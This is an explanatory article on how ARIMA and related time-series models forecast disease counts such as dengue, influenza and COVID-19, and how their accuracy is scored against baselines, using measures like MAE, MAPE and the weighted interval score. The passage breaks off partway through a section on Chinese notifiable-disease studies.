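# ARIMA and similar time-series models in public health forecasting, and how accurate their forecasts have been

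## How an ARIMA model makes a forecast from disease counts

Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models forecast a series of numbers from its recent values, the changes between them, and the errors of earlier forecasts. In public health, researchers apply them to weekly or monthly counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, usually to forecast a disease such as dengue, influenza or COVID-19 a few weeks or months ahead. The models do not represent infection or immunity. They are popular largely because they need only the counts and free software can fit one in seconds.

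Disease counts form a time series when they are recorded at regular intervals and in the same way. On Guadeloupe, a French island territory in the Caribbean, a network of family doctors reports every week how many patients have symptoms of dengue, a viral disease carried by mosquitoes. Scaling that number up to the whole island and dividing by the population gives a weekly rate. Gharbi, Quenel and colleagues (2011), in *Time series analysis of dengue incidence in Guadeloupe, French West Indies*, fitted an ARIMA model to the rates for 2000 to 2006 and used it to forecast 2007. Successive weeks resemble each other because this week's patients are the source of next week's infections, and the same months tend to look alike from year to year. ARIMA models use both patterns to make forecasts.

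### Origins in the study of influenza deaths

Statistical forecasting of disease began with estimates of expected deaths. Doctors seldom confirm influenza with a laboratory test before a patient dies, so statisticians estimate an epidemic's death toll by subtracting the number of deaths expected without it from the actual total. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Bureau of the Census published one of the first such calculations in March 1919, comparing death rates in 31 large cities during the pandemic winter with those of the winter before.

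In 1963 Robert Serfling, who worked for the CDC, replaced the previous year's figure with a regression on the calendar. In its weekly form the equation is

expected deaths in week t = a + b·t + c·sin(2πt/52) + d·cos(2πt/52)

The term b·t follows a slow trend, and the sine and cosine terms together form a smooth yearly cycle. Serfling himself used four-week periods, 13 to the year. Deaths more than 1.64 standard deviations above the curve, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty, marked a possible epidemic, and two such periods in a row confirmed it.

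Serfling's curve depends only on the date. If deaths have run above it for three weeks, its value for the fourth week does not change, although anyone watching the numbers would expect another high week. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularized ARIMA models with their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, which gave a working procedure for using this carry-over from one observation to the next.

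Epidemiologists began using it about a decade later. In *An evaluation of Influenza mortality surveillance, 1962–1979* (1981), Choi and Thacker forecast expected pneumonia and influenza deaths from a time-series analysis of past deaths, apparently the first use of ARIMA for this purpose. They found the forecasts more accurate than those from the regression the CDC was using. In *Mortality during influenza epidemics in the United States, 1967-1978* (1982), they used a time-series analysis to estimate excess deaths in eight epidemics and suggested combining it with regression in future. *Excess Mortality Associated with Influenza Epidemics in Portugal, 1980 to 2004* (2011) describes one such combination. To keep past epidemics from inflating the baseline, the researchers deleted the epidemic weeks, filled the gaps with values from a Serfling-type regression, and fitted a seasonal ARIMA model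 to the completed series.

Both methods are still in use. In 2026, *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* applied a Serfling regression to 522 weeks of hospital records from Ecuador and counted 50 epidemic weeks, with about 77,000 discharges above the seasonal baseline. *Measuring the excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Northern Territory*, also from 2026, used an ARIMA model and death records from 1997 to 2019 to estimate how many deaths to expect in that part of Australia.

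### Building the equation

**Autoregression** is a regression of the series on its own earlier values. In the simplest case, where y(t) is the count in week t,

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here c is a constant, φ is a coefficient that the software estimates from the data, and e(t) is the error, the part of this week's count that last week's does not account for. If a disease averages 50 cases a week, φ is 0.8, and this week brings 100 cases, next week's forecast keeps 80% of the 50 extra cases, which makes 90. The forecasts for the two weeks after that are 82 and 76. Whatever the starting count, the forecast gradually returns to the average. The order p is the number of past weeks on the right-hand side of the equation.

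Many disease series have no fixed average to drift back to. A new virus arrives, or testing expands, and the counts move to a different level and stay there. **Differencing** deals with this by modeling the change from week to week in place of the count:

w(t) = y(t) − y(t−1)

The forecaster predicts the changes and then adds them to the last observed count, which is the "integrated" part of the name. The order d is the number of times the series is differenced. It is commonly one, and when it is two, the model works with changes in the changes. *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016), a study of dengue in Mexico, notes that a difference gives the latest slope of the case curve, and so a crude approximation to the disease's reproductive rate, the number of people each case goes on to infect.

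**Moving-average** terms use the errors of earlier forecasts. Suppose last week's forecast was 100 cases and 120 were reported, an error of 20. Some of that error may reflect a real increase and some may be noise, such as a clinic reporting two weeks of cases at once. A model with one difference and one moving-average coefficient, θ = −0.6, starts from the observed 120 and subtracts 60% of the error, so its next forecast is 120 − 12 = 108. With θ = 0, it would subtract nothing and forecast 120. The order q is the number of past errors in the equation.

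Put together, the three parts make an ARIMA(p,d,q) model:

w(t) = c + φ₁w(t−1) + … + φₚw(t−p) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q) + e(t)

where w is the series after d differences. ARIMA(1,0,0) is the autoregression above, and ARIMA(0,1,1) is the model that forecast 108. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant has no coefficients at all. Its forecast for every future week is the last observed value, which makes it the persistence baseline against which forecasters often measure more elaborate models.

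### Seasons and outside variables

A seasonal ARIMA model (SARIMA) adds a second set of terms that reach back whole years. Its notation is (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)ₛ, where s is the number of observations in a year, 12 for monthly data and 52 for weekly. A seasonal difference (D = 1) subtracts the value from the same week last year. The P terms use values from one, two or more years back, and the Q terms use the forecast errors from those weeks. Statisticians write the whole model compactly with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that B·y(t) = y(t−1):

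Φ(Bˢ) φ(B) (1−B)ᵈ (1−Bˢ)ᴰ y(t) = c + Θ(Bˢ) θ(B) e(t)

Each Greek letter stands for a polynomial in B. For example, φ(B) is 1 − φ₁B − … − φ_pB^p, and θ(B) is 1 + θ₁B + … + θ_qB^q.

The Guadeloupe model shows what this means in practice. Gharbi and colleagues settled on a SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₅₂ for the logarithm of the weekly rate. With their estimated coefficients, −0.61 for the ordinary moving-average term and −0.89 for the seasonal one, it multiplies out to

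y(t) = y(t−1) + (y(t−52) − y(t−53)) − 0.61e(t−1) − 0.89e(t−52) + 0.54e(t−53) + e(t)

The forecast starts from last week's value, adds the change between the same two weeks a year earlier, and then corrects for past forecast errors. The seasonal coefficient is close to −1, so the seasonal pattern behaves like an average over many years, and a single epidemic changes it little. For example, an unexpectedly high count in week 30 of one year barely alters the forecast for week 30 of the next.

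Seasonal terms require a longer series. The first seasonal difference depends on a value from a year earlier, so it can't be calculated for the first year of data. A model with three years of seasonal lags needs at least three years of history before it can forecast.

An ARIMAX model also uses outside variables. In the usual form the count is the sum of a regression on the outside variable x, observed L weeks earlier, and a remainder n that follows an ARIMA model:

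y(t) = β·x(t−L) + n(t)

Any two seasonal series tend to correlate because both follow the yearly cycle, so x and L must be chosen with care. Gharbi and colleagues therefore fitted a SARIMA model to each weather series as well as to dengue, and looked for correlations between what the models left unexplained. Minimum temperature five weeks earlier and average temperature eleven weeks earlier improved the dengue forecasts. Humidity did not improve them significantly, and rainfall showed no clear link with the disease. The best model, which used minimum temperature, had a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 0.72 in 2007, against 0.76 to 0.98 for the model without weather, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. On a logarithmic scale, 0.72 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of about two. The forecasts were tested on only one year of data from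 one island.

Outside variables also become harder to use the further ahead a forecast looks. If a model uses the temperature from five weeks earlier, measured temperatures cover only the first five weeks of the forecast, and after that someone has to forecast the weather too. In Johansson and colleagues' work on Mexico, the most useful temperature reading was four months old, so their models with weather could not make forecasts five or six months ahead. Calendar variables avoid the problem because their future values are known. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Near-term forecasts of influenza-like illness*, gave their ARIMA model the week number as an outside variable, because the share of US doctor visits that are for flu-like symptoms jumps around Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year.

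### Taking logarithms first

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the counts before any of these steps. Outbreaks grow by multiplication, which logarithms turn into addition, so a rise from 10 to 20 cases and a rise from 100 to 200 are both a step of 0.69 on the natural-log scale. The equations above also assume that errors have the same spread every week. Raw counts don't fit this assumption because a miss of 30 cases would be very large in the quiet season and small at a peak, whereas percentage misses are more even. Converting the forecast back from logarithms also always gives a positive number, so the model can't forecast fewer than zero cases.

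Because zero has no logarithm, the Guadeloupe and Mexico studies added one to every value before transforming it. Johansson and colleagues suggest thinking of the extra case as an allowance for infections that might arrive from elsewhere. Adding one has little effect when counts are large, but it distorts the series when they are small, because a rise from 0 cases to 1 becomes the same size as a rise from 99 to 199.

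### Choosing the orders

Analysts first choose the number of differences, either by plotting the series and looking for a trend or a shifting level, or by using a formal test. The KPSS test, which Kandula and Shaman used, assumes that the series needs no differencing. If the data are inconsistent with that, the analyst differences the series once and tests again. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test assumes that the series does need differencing, so it tends to lead to more of it. An unnecessary difference widens the forecast's prediction intervals.

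The Box-Jenkins method uses two plots to choose p and q. The autocorrelation plot shows how strongly the series correlates with itself one week earlier, two weeks earlier, and so on. The partial autocorrelation plot shows the same correlations after removing the effect of the weeks in between. According to *ARIMA*, a set of university lecture notes (Susmel, 2020), a series needs q moving-average terms if its autocorrelations drop to zero after lag q, and p autoregressive terms if its partial autocorrelations drop to zero after lag p. If both fade gradually, it needs some of each. After differencing, the Guadeloupe series had sharp spikes in the autocorrelation plot at one week and at 52 weeks, and a more gradual fade in the partial plot. That pattern points to one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average term, which is the model Gharbi and colleagues chose.

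Real plots are often ambiguous, so analysts also compare candidate models with Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

In the formula AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and k is the number of coefficients. A lower AIC is better. Adding coefficients always fits the past at least as well, so the 2k term penalizes them, and an extra coefficient lowers AIC only if it raises ln L by more than one. AIC can't be used to choose the number of differences, because differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes, so the tests for differencing come first.

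The number of candidates grows quickly. Allowing p and q to run from 0 to 3 and P and Q from 0 to 1 already gives 480 possible models, once the choices of differencing and of a constant are included. The function auto.arima, in the free statistical language R, takes a shortcut that Rob Hyndman and Yeasmin Khandakar published in 2008. Kandula and Shaman describe the version without seasons:

1. Fit four starting models, with (p,q) equal to (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), and keep the one with the lowest AIC.
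2. Change p, q or both by one in either direction, and move to the best of these neighbors if its AIC is lower.
3. Repeat until no neighbor improves on the current model or the search reaches its preset limits.

The search can stop at a model that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, and the function's documentation recommends the slower full search for analyzing a single series. Because the procedure needs no human judgment, a forecaster can rerun it every week. Kandula and Shaman did so because they thought the growth, peak and decline of a flu season may each need different orders.

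Johansson and colleagues instead drew up a short list of models in advance, with up to three monthly lags, up to three yearly lags, at most one difference of each kind and no moving-average terms. They then judged the models by how well they forecast months outside the data used for fitting. They did this to limit overfitting, where a model matches random variation in past data.

Whichever method is used, the last step is to check that the residuals, the errors left after fitting the model, are random noise. If this week's residual helps to predict next week's, the model has missed a pattern in the data. The Ljung-Box test combines the residual autocorrelations at several lags into one statistic, and a small p-value suggests that some pattern remains. The Guadeloupe model passed, with a p-value above 0.05.

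Residuals that look like noise do not guarantee good forecasts. *ARIMA vs ETS*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, compares two models of quarterly cement production that both left such residuals. The ARIMA model fitted the training years slightly better but forecast the following years worse, with a root mean square error of 0.200 against 0.184 for the ETS model. This is a single series from outside medicine, but the same caution applies to any study that reports only how closely a model fits the data used to build it.

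### A forecast worked by hand

Suppose that a district had 100 cases last week and 150 this week, and that an ARIMA(1,1,0) model of the logged counts has a coefficient of 0.6, no constant, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. With w standing for the weekly change in the log count, the model is

w(t) = 0.6·w(t−1) + e(t)

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605 and that of 150 is 5.011, so the latest change is 0.405. The forecast for next week's change is 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.243. Adding it to 5.011 gives 5.254, and the exponential of 5.254 is 191 cases.

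To forecast the week after next, the model uses its forecast of next week's change, 0.243, because the actual change has not been observed yet. It sets the future error to its expected value of zero. The new change is 0.6 × 0.243 = 0.146, which brings the log count to 5.400 and the forecast to 221 cases. The third week's change adds 0.088 to the log count and gives a forecast of 242 cases. Each forecast change is 60% of the one before, so all the future changes add up to 0.405 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.608, and the forecast levels off at 150 × e^0.608, or about 276 cases.

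The intervals come from the standard error of the forecast, which grows with the horizon. Lecture notes from Florida State University give the general formula for a forecast k steps ahead:

standard error = σ·√(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ²ₖ₋₁)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and each ψ measures how much a one-unit error in one week changes the series a given number of weeks later. One week ahead, the standard error is 0.2, so the 95% interval is 5.254 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or 4.862 to 5.646 in logs and 129 to 283 cases. Two weeks ahead, next week's error counts once in full and again at 60%, because it also affects the following week's change. So ψ₁ is 1.6, and the standard error is 0.2 × √(1 + 1.6²) = 0.377. The 95% interval is 5.400 ± 0.740, or 106 to 464 cases.

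| Weeks ahead | Change in log count | Log count | Forecast cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (observed) | 0.405 | 5.011 | 150 | |
| 1 | 0.243 | 5.254 | 191 | 129 to 283 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 5.400 | 221 | 106 to 464 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 5.487 | 242 | 83 to 702 |
| Long run | 0 | 5.619 | 276 | widens without limit |

The intervals extend further above the forecast than below it, because equal distances on the log scale are equal ratios in cases. For the same reason, 191 is the median of the forecast distribution, and the mean is about 195. By the third week the interval runs from little more than half the current count to almost five times that count, which is not much help to a hospital deciding how many beds to open. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the coefficient of 0.6 were exactly right and the epidemic were certain to keep behaving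 as it did in the data used for fitting.

The forecast also never turns down. Each predicted change is a positive fraction of a positive number, so the curve flattens toward 276 and stays there. The lower end of every interval allows for a fall, but the central forecast cannot contain a peak, because nothing in the equation represents the people or the behavior that end an epidemic. This model forecasts a decline only after one has begun. If 140 cases are reported next week, the latest change becomes negative, and the forecast for the following week drops to 134. Seasonal terms can add a peak to a forecast, but only at the time of year when cases peaked in earlier years.

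The constant makes a large difference over longer horizons. With a constant of 0.02 in the same equation, the weekly change would settle at 0.02 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.05, and the forecast would grow by about 5% a week indefinitely. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains that auto.arima by default includes a constant when d is 0 or 1 if doing so improves the AIC, so a user can get a forecast that keeps growing without having chosen to include a constant.

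### Related models

Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink as the values get older. Simple exponential smoothing is the same as ARIMA(0,1,1). The model that forecast 108 cases above is a smoothing model that gives the newest observation a weight of 0.4. According to OTexts, every linear exponential smoothing method has an ARIMA equivalent, but the non-linear methods do not.

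Some forecasters remove the seasonal pattern before fitting a model. Kandula and Shaman tested a version that removes the yearly cycle, fits an ARIMA model to the remainder, then adds the cycle back. Its forecast intervals tend to be narrower than those of an ordinary ARIMA model because they leave out uncertainty about the cycle.

Prophet, which Facebook released in 2017, fits a trend whose slope can change at certain dates, together with yearly and weekly cycles and holiday effects. In its basic form it does not use the latest counts as predictors, so it is more like Serfling's regression than ARIMA.

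An autoregressive neural network uses the same past values as an autoregression but passes them through a layer of intermediate units, so the forecast does not have to be a straight-line function of them. For monthly data, a network might use the values from the previous six months and from the same month in the previous two years, with three intermediate units.

Autoregressive models for counts replace the normally distributed errors of ARIMA with a distribution for whole numbers, such as the Poisson or the negative binomial, whose average depends on recent counts. They can handle weeks with no cases without the need to add one to each count before taking logarithms, so they suit rare diseases and small districts.

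## How a forecast is checked against what happened

Once next week's count is known, researchers can compare it with the forecast above of 191 cases, with a 95% interval of 129 to 283. One comparison reveals little, because a bad model's forecast can be close by chance, and even a good model's 95% interval should miss the count about one week in twenty. To judge a model, researchers need many forecasts, each made with only the information available at the time, and a score that combines their errors.

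### From fitted curves to forecasts on record

A model's fit to the data used to build it is the weakest evidence of its forecast accuracy. Papers often show this fit as a chart on which the model's curve runs close to the reported counts, with a high R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for. Each point on that curve is a forecast one week ahead, but the model's coefficients come from the whole series, including later weeks. Almost any model fits well when neighboring weeks have similar counts. If the counts in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.95, repeating last week's number gives an R² of 0.90. A good fit therefore shows only that the model can describe past data, though a poor fit is a useful warning.

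In a held-out test, the analyst sets aside the end of the series, fits the model to the rest and forecasts the missing part. Gharbi and colleagues did this for dengue in Guadeloupe, holding out 2007. The test year then has no influence on the coefficients, but it covers only one dengue season, and errors in nearby weeks tend to be similar. A model that misses the start of an outbreak in July will probably be wrong in August and September too, so 52 weekly errors provide much less information than 52 independent ones would.

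The held-out data also stops being a fair test once the analyst uses it to choose between models. In *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2025), researchers trained nine kinds of model, including ARIMA, to forecast six diseases in eight countries one month ahead, and retrained them once on an extra year of data. For each disease and place, they then picked the model with the smallest error on the test data and called the result an ensemble. With nine candidates, one will often do well partly by chance, so the chosen model's error is likely to be larger in a new year. A fair estimate of that error would need more data that played no part in the choice.

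A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from many dates. The analyst fits the model to all the data before, say, the first week of 2015, forecasts the next four weeks, then moves forward one week and repeats the process. Two years of this produces 104 forecasts at each horizon, usually covering rises, peaks and quiet months. Every modelling choice has to be based only on the data available at each forecast date. If the analyst uses the full series to choose the orders of an ARIMA model or the lag of a temperature variable, information from the future leaks into the test even if the coefficients are re-estimated each week.

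### When the counts themselves change

Most rolling-origin tests use the final version of the data, which no forecaster had at the time. Clinics and laboratories report late, and these delays bias the latest counts downward until the missing reports come in (*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, 2025).

This matters a great deal for time-series models because they start from the latest count. The forecast of 191 was based on a rise from 100 cases to 150. If the health agency had first published 125 for this week and raised it to 150 a month later, a forecaster working at the time would have seen a rise to only 125, and the same equation would have given 143. If 200 cases then occurred, that forecast would have missed by 57 cases, while a retrospective test on final data would show a miss of only 9.

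To avoid this, a researcher can run the rolling-origin test on the data as first published, if someone saved each week's release. The results can differ noticeably from those on revised data. According to ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*, a comparison of US influenza forecasts found that reporting delays were strongly associated with lower accuracy in some regions.

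Revisions also make it less clear what outcome a forecast should be scored against. Researchers usually wait for the figures to settle. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, for example, scored that winter's hospital forecasts against data published on May 3, 2024. Some counts never become reliable. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) rescored European COVID-19 forecasts but left out about 13% of the weekly observations, nearly all because the project that collected the forecasts had flagged them as anomalies. Leaving them out is sensible for a study of scoring methods, but the forecasters had to work through those weeks without knowing which numbers were wrong.

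Hindsight can influence even a test on saved releases, because the researcher knows how the epidemic went. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026), researchers ran eight models on finalized COVID-19 case data from July 2020 to December 2021. All eight beat a persistence baseline, compared with only 7 of the 22 models that teams had run in real time. The researchers caution that this is not a strict head-to-head test. The earlier teams had only the data available on the day, and the newer models came from people who had lived through the pandemic. The comparison can't separate those advantages from improvements in the models.

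In a prospective test, forecasters record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), the researchers also registered their study plan in advance. They scored the forecasts against two separate compilations of the official figures, with similar overall results. Prospective tests are slow, and no one can rerun them. They cover only the seasons that occur during the test, so a test over two mild winters provides little evidence of how a model would handle a severe one. Publishing a forecast may also change what people do, and so change the count it was meant to predict.

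### Scoring a single number

The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss. With y for the observed count, ŷ for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

An MAE of 30 cases is excellent for a large city and useless for a village. Many papers therefore report the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / y

MAPE looks easy to compare between places, but it is undefined for a week with no cases and can become very large for a week with one or two. Forecasting 191 cases when 300 occur gives an error of 36%, while forecasting 300 when 191 occur gives an error of 57%. The error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high, so choosing models by MAPE tends to favor those that forecast low. For cumulative counts, almost any model can have a tiny MAPE, because most of the total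 is already known on the day of the forecast.

Relative MAE avoids most of these problems by comparing two models on the same weeks:

relative MAE = MAE of the model / MAE of the reference model

If a model misses by 24 cases on average and the persistence baseline misses by 30, the relative MAE is 0.8. The ratio can still be calculated when a week has no cases, and it means the same thing in a city as in a village. It measures only the error of the central forecast and doesn't account for the forecaster's uncertainty.

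### Scoring the uncertainty

Coverage is the most direct check on a prediction interval:

coverage = number of outcomes inside the interval / number of forecasts

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. Lower coverage means the intervals were too narrow, and higher coverage means they were wider than necessary. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) calculated coverage for two models' one-week forecasts of flu-like illness in the 2016/2017 US season. The 80% intervals of a SARIMA model covered 88% of the outcomes, and those of the other model covered all of them. Coverage alone can't rank models, because an interval from zero to the whole population would always contain the outcome.

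The log score uses the full forecast distribution. It is the natural logarithm of the probability p(y) that the forecast gave to the count that occurred:

log score = ln p(y)

The hand-worked forecast gave a probability of about 1% to exactly 200 cases, for a log score of −4.6, and about 0.05% to exactly 300, for a log score of −7.5. Higher scores are better. The log score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe. Its drawback is that a forecast scores minus infinity if it gives zero probability to something that then happens, and one such week makes the average minus infinity too.

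The log score also needs a probability for every possible count, and since 2020 many teams have submitted only a median and a set of intervals. The weighted interval score (WIS) is designed for that format. For one interval with lower end l and upper end u, at a level of 100(1 − α)%, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)·(y − u) if y is above u

The width counts against the forecast every time, and an outcome outside the interval adds a penalty that grows with the distance. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each case beyond the end adds 40 points. With K intervals and a median m, the full score is

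WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The hand-worked forecast has a median of 191 and one interval, 129 to 283, so K is 1 and the WIS formula simplifies to |y − 191|/3 + IS/60. If 200 cases occur, the median is off by 9. The outcome is inside the interval, so the interval score is the interval's width, 154, and the WIS is 9/3 + 154/60 = 5.6. If 300 cases occur, the median is off by 109 and the outcome is 17 cases above the interval. The interval score is then 154 + 40 × 17 = 834, and the WIS is 109/3 + 834/60 = 50.2.

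| Cases that occur | Part due to the median | Part due to the width | Part due to falling outside | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 300 | 36.3 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 50.2 |

The WIS is a proper score. Like the MAE, it is measured in cases, and with no intervals it equals the absolute error. The projects that collect COVID-19 forecasts ask for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, so their scores depend on the whole forecast distribution rather than one arbitrarily chosen interval.

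The weighted interval score (WIS) and the log score can rank the same two forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, for a hypothetical outcome of 190 cases. The lower, more spread-out forecast got the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because it gave 190 slightly more probability. The higher forecast got the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, *Correction*, 2022), because its distribution lay closer to 190. A hospital that had prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower, so the WIS seems to favor the more useful forecast for that purpose.

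### Choosing the baseline

A WIS of 5.6 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so researchers divide it by the score of a baseline:

relative WIS = WIS of the model / WIS of the baseline

The most common baseline is persistence, which predicts the last observed value, with intervals based on the size of past week-to-week changes. According to *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026), the US forecast hubs' version counts each past change as both a rise and a fall, so the median stays at the last value.

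Suppose this baseline gives a median of 150 and a 95% interval of 100 to 225 for the hand-worked example. If 200 cases occur, its WIS is 18.8 and the ARIMA model's relative WIS is 0.30. If the epidemic turns downward and 140 cases occur, the baseline's WIS is 5.4, the ARIMA model's is 19.6, and the relative WIS is 3.6. A persistence baseline is easier to beat while an epidemic is climbing than when it levels off, so an average relative WIS depends partly on which weeks the test covers.

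Teams also skip weeks, and a team that submits no forecasts during a difficult peak would look better than it should. Bosse and colleagues describe the usual remedy. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the targets that both forecast. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, and an average model scores 1. Each model's relative skill is then divided by the baseline model's, so that the baseline scores 1.

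Whether a model is judged to forecast well can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Stapper and Funk (2025), in *Mind the Baseline*, rescored forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs against ten baselines. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one was used. Some choices of baseline also changed how the models ranked. None of the ten met all of the paper's criteria for a suitable reference, and baselines with good coverage did not necessarily forecast well.

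Different simple rules work well for different forecasts. Last week's count is a strong forecast of next week's but a poor forecast of the count in six months, when the average for that time of year is much harder to beat. For a rare disease, even a forecast of no cases can be hard to beat. In *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, Keyel and Kilpatrick tried ten simple rules on human cases of West Nile virus in the United States, and one that always predicted no cases was among the strongest. They argue that R² is not enough because it compares a model only with the overall average. A forecasting study should therefore use a baseline suited to the horizon, and preferably more than one. In the German and Polish study, the researchers used three: the last value, an extrapolation of the recent trend, and exponential smoothing.

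Small differences in relative WIS may also be chance, so a score of 0.97 over one winter is not clear evidence that a model is better. The Diebold-Mariano test compares two models' scores forecast by forecast, but Bracher and colleagues note that it has no widely accepted extension to many places at once. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) used no formal test in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* because it was unclear how best to run one across many models. They also acknowledged that the right baseline for an epidemic is not obvious.

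### Raw counts or logged counts

WIS and MAE on raw counts depend mostly on the weeks and places with the most cases. Taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring makes the scores measure relative error, which can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, model A catches the start of an outbreak but overshoots the peak, while model B misses the start but predicts the peak well. Model B could score better on raw counts and model A better on logarithms.

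| | Observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| Peak | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Average miss in cases | | 252.5 | 70 |
| Average miss in natural logs | | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Model B scores much better on raw counts because its forecast was only 40 cases too low in the early rise, while A's was 500 too high at the peak. On the log scale, A scores better because B's early forecast was too low by a factor of three. A hospital manager worried about running out of beds might prefer B, while an official who needs early warning would want A.

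Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on both the raw and log scales. They include the log scale because the error in the log count reflects the error in the epidemic's growth rate. If one forecaster overestimates the weekly growth rate by 0.1 and another underestimates it by 0.1, their errors after four weeks are the same size on the log scale, but in raw cases the overestimate's error is about one and a half times as large. When they rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub, the ranking for any single forecast stayed much the same, but rankings averaged over many weeks and countries changed considerably. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

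A weakness of the log scale is that scores at low counts depend on the number, usually one, that researchers add to each count before taking logarithms. Forecast intervals that include zero also become very wide on this scale, which is one reason the hub's baseline did worse on it. A model can therefore improve relative to its baseline only because the scale changed.

### How often published studies meet these standards

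Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* that people rarely evaluate epidemic forecasts during or after the event. Studies that do test their forecasts may be hard to compare. Of the 27 studies of population-wide forecasts in the review *Influenza Forecasting in Human Populations* (2014), 16 checked predictions of weekly incidence, and the rest checked other outcomes.

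*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist meant to improve reporting and developed with a panel of 46 modelers and users of forecasts. Under the checklist, researchers should state whether they made their forecasts prospectively or retrospectively and describe how they validated the model. They should also justify their accuracy measure and forecast horizon, explain the uncertainty, and where possible compare the results with a simple benchmark. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a study that tests its model on the data used to fit it can still comply if it discloses this.

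In *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, Qi, Nobel and colleagues (2026) used criteria that drew on EPIFORGE. They found 19 studies that forecast diarrhea in whole populations, and only three had tested their forecasts on later data that the model had not seen. Most of the others relied on measures of fit, residual checks or similar diagnostics. The sample is small and covers one disease, but many of the studies used the kinds of time-series and regression model described here.

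In *Predicting infectious disease for biopreparedness and response*, Keshavamurthy, Dixon and colleagues (2022) reviewed 237 articles published between 2001 and May 2021 and reported that less than 10% addressed uncertainty quantification, computational efficiency and missing data. They excluded studies that relied mainly on traditional statistical methods, including autoregressive moving-average models, so the figure describes machine learning papers and doesn't apply to ARIMA papers. ARIMA software produces prediction intervals automatically, which makes it easier to report uncertainty but not to check whether the intervals are right.

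Models that represent infection explicitly have similar gaps. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* (2026) covers 42 studies of intestinal worms. Six compared the model's predictions with independent data, 20 reported no validation or did not specify their method, and seven quantified their uncertainty. Many of these models are used to compare control strategies, not to forecast next month's cases. A rolling-origin test would therefore not suit all of them, but some kind of independent check would.

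## Monthly counts of notifiable diseases

Notifiable diseases are those that doctors and laboratories must by law report to the health authorities. China lists 41 of them, and a national reporting system set up in 2004 gives researchers a monthly series for each. Many ARIMA papers on such data fit a model to several years of counts, forecast a held-out final year from a single starting date, and report the average percentage error.

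### Nine diseases in China, forecast for 2012

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Applications and Comparisons of Four Time Series Models in Epidemiological Surveillance Data*, fitted four methods to monthly rates from 2005 to 2011 and forecast 2012. Two of the methods divided each month's rate by a seasonal index, which for brucellosis was 1.78 in June and 0.34 in January. They then extended the remaining trend, one with a straight line and the other with exponential smoothing, and multiplied the result by the seasonal index. The other two were a seasonal ARIMA model and a support vector machine (SVM), a machine learning method that can fit curved relationships. The SVM's input was the previous twelve months.

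For brucellosis, a bacterial infection caught mainly from livestock, the researchers chose a SARIMA(0,0,0)(1,1,0)₁₂:

y(t) = y(t−12) + Φ·[y(t−12) − y(t−24)] + e(t)

This model ignores recent months. It takes the same month last year and adds a multiple of the change from the year before. For schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, they chose a SARIMA(0,0,1)(0,1,0)₁₂:

y(t) = y(t−12) + θ·e(t−1) + e(t)

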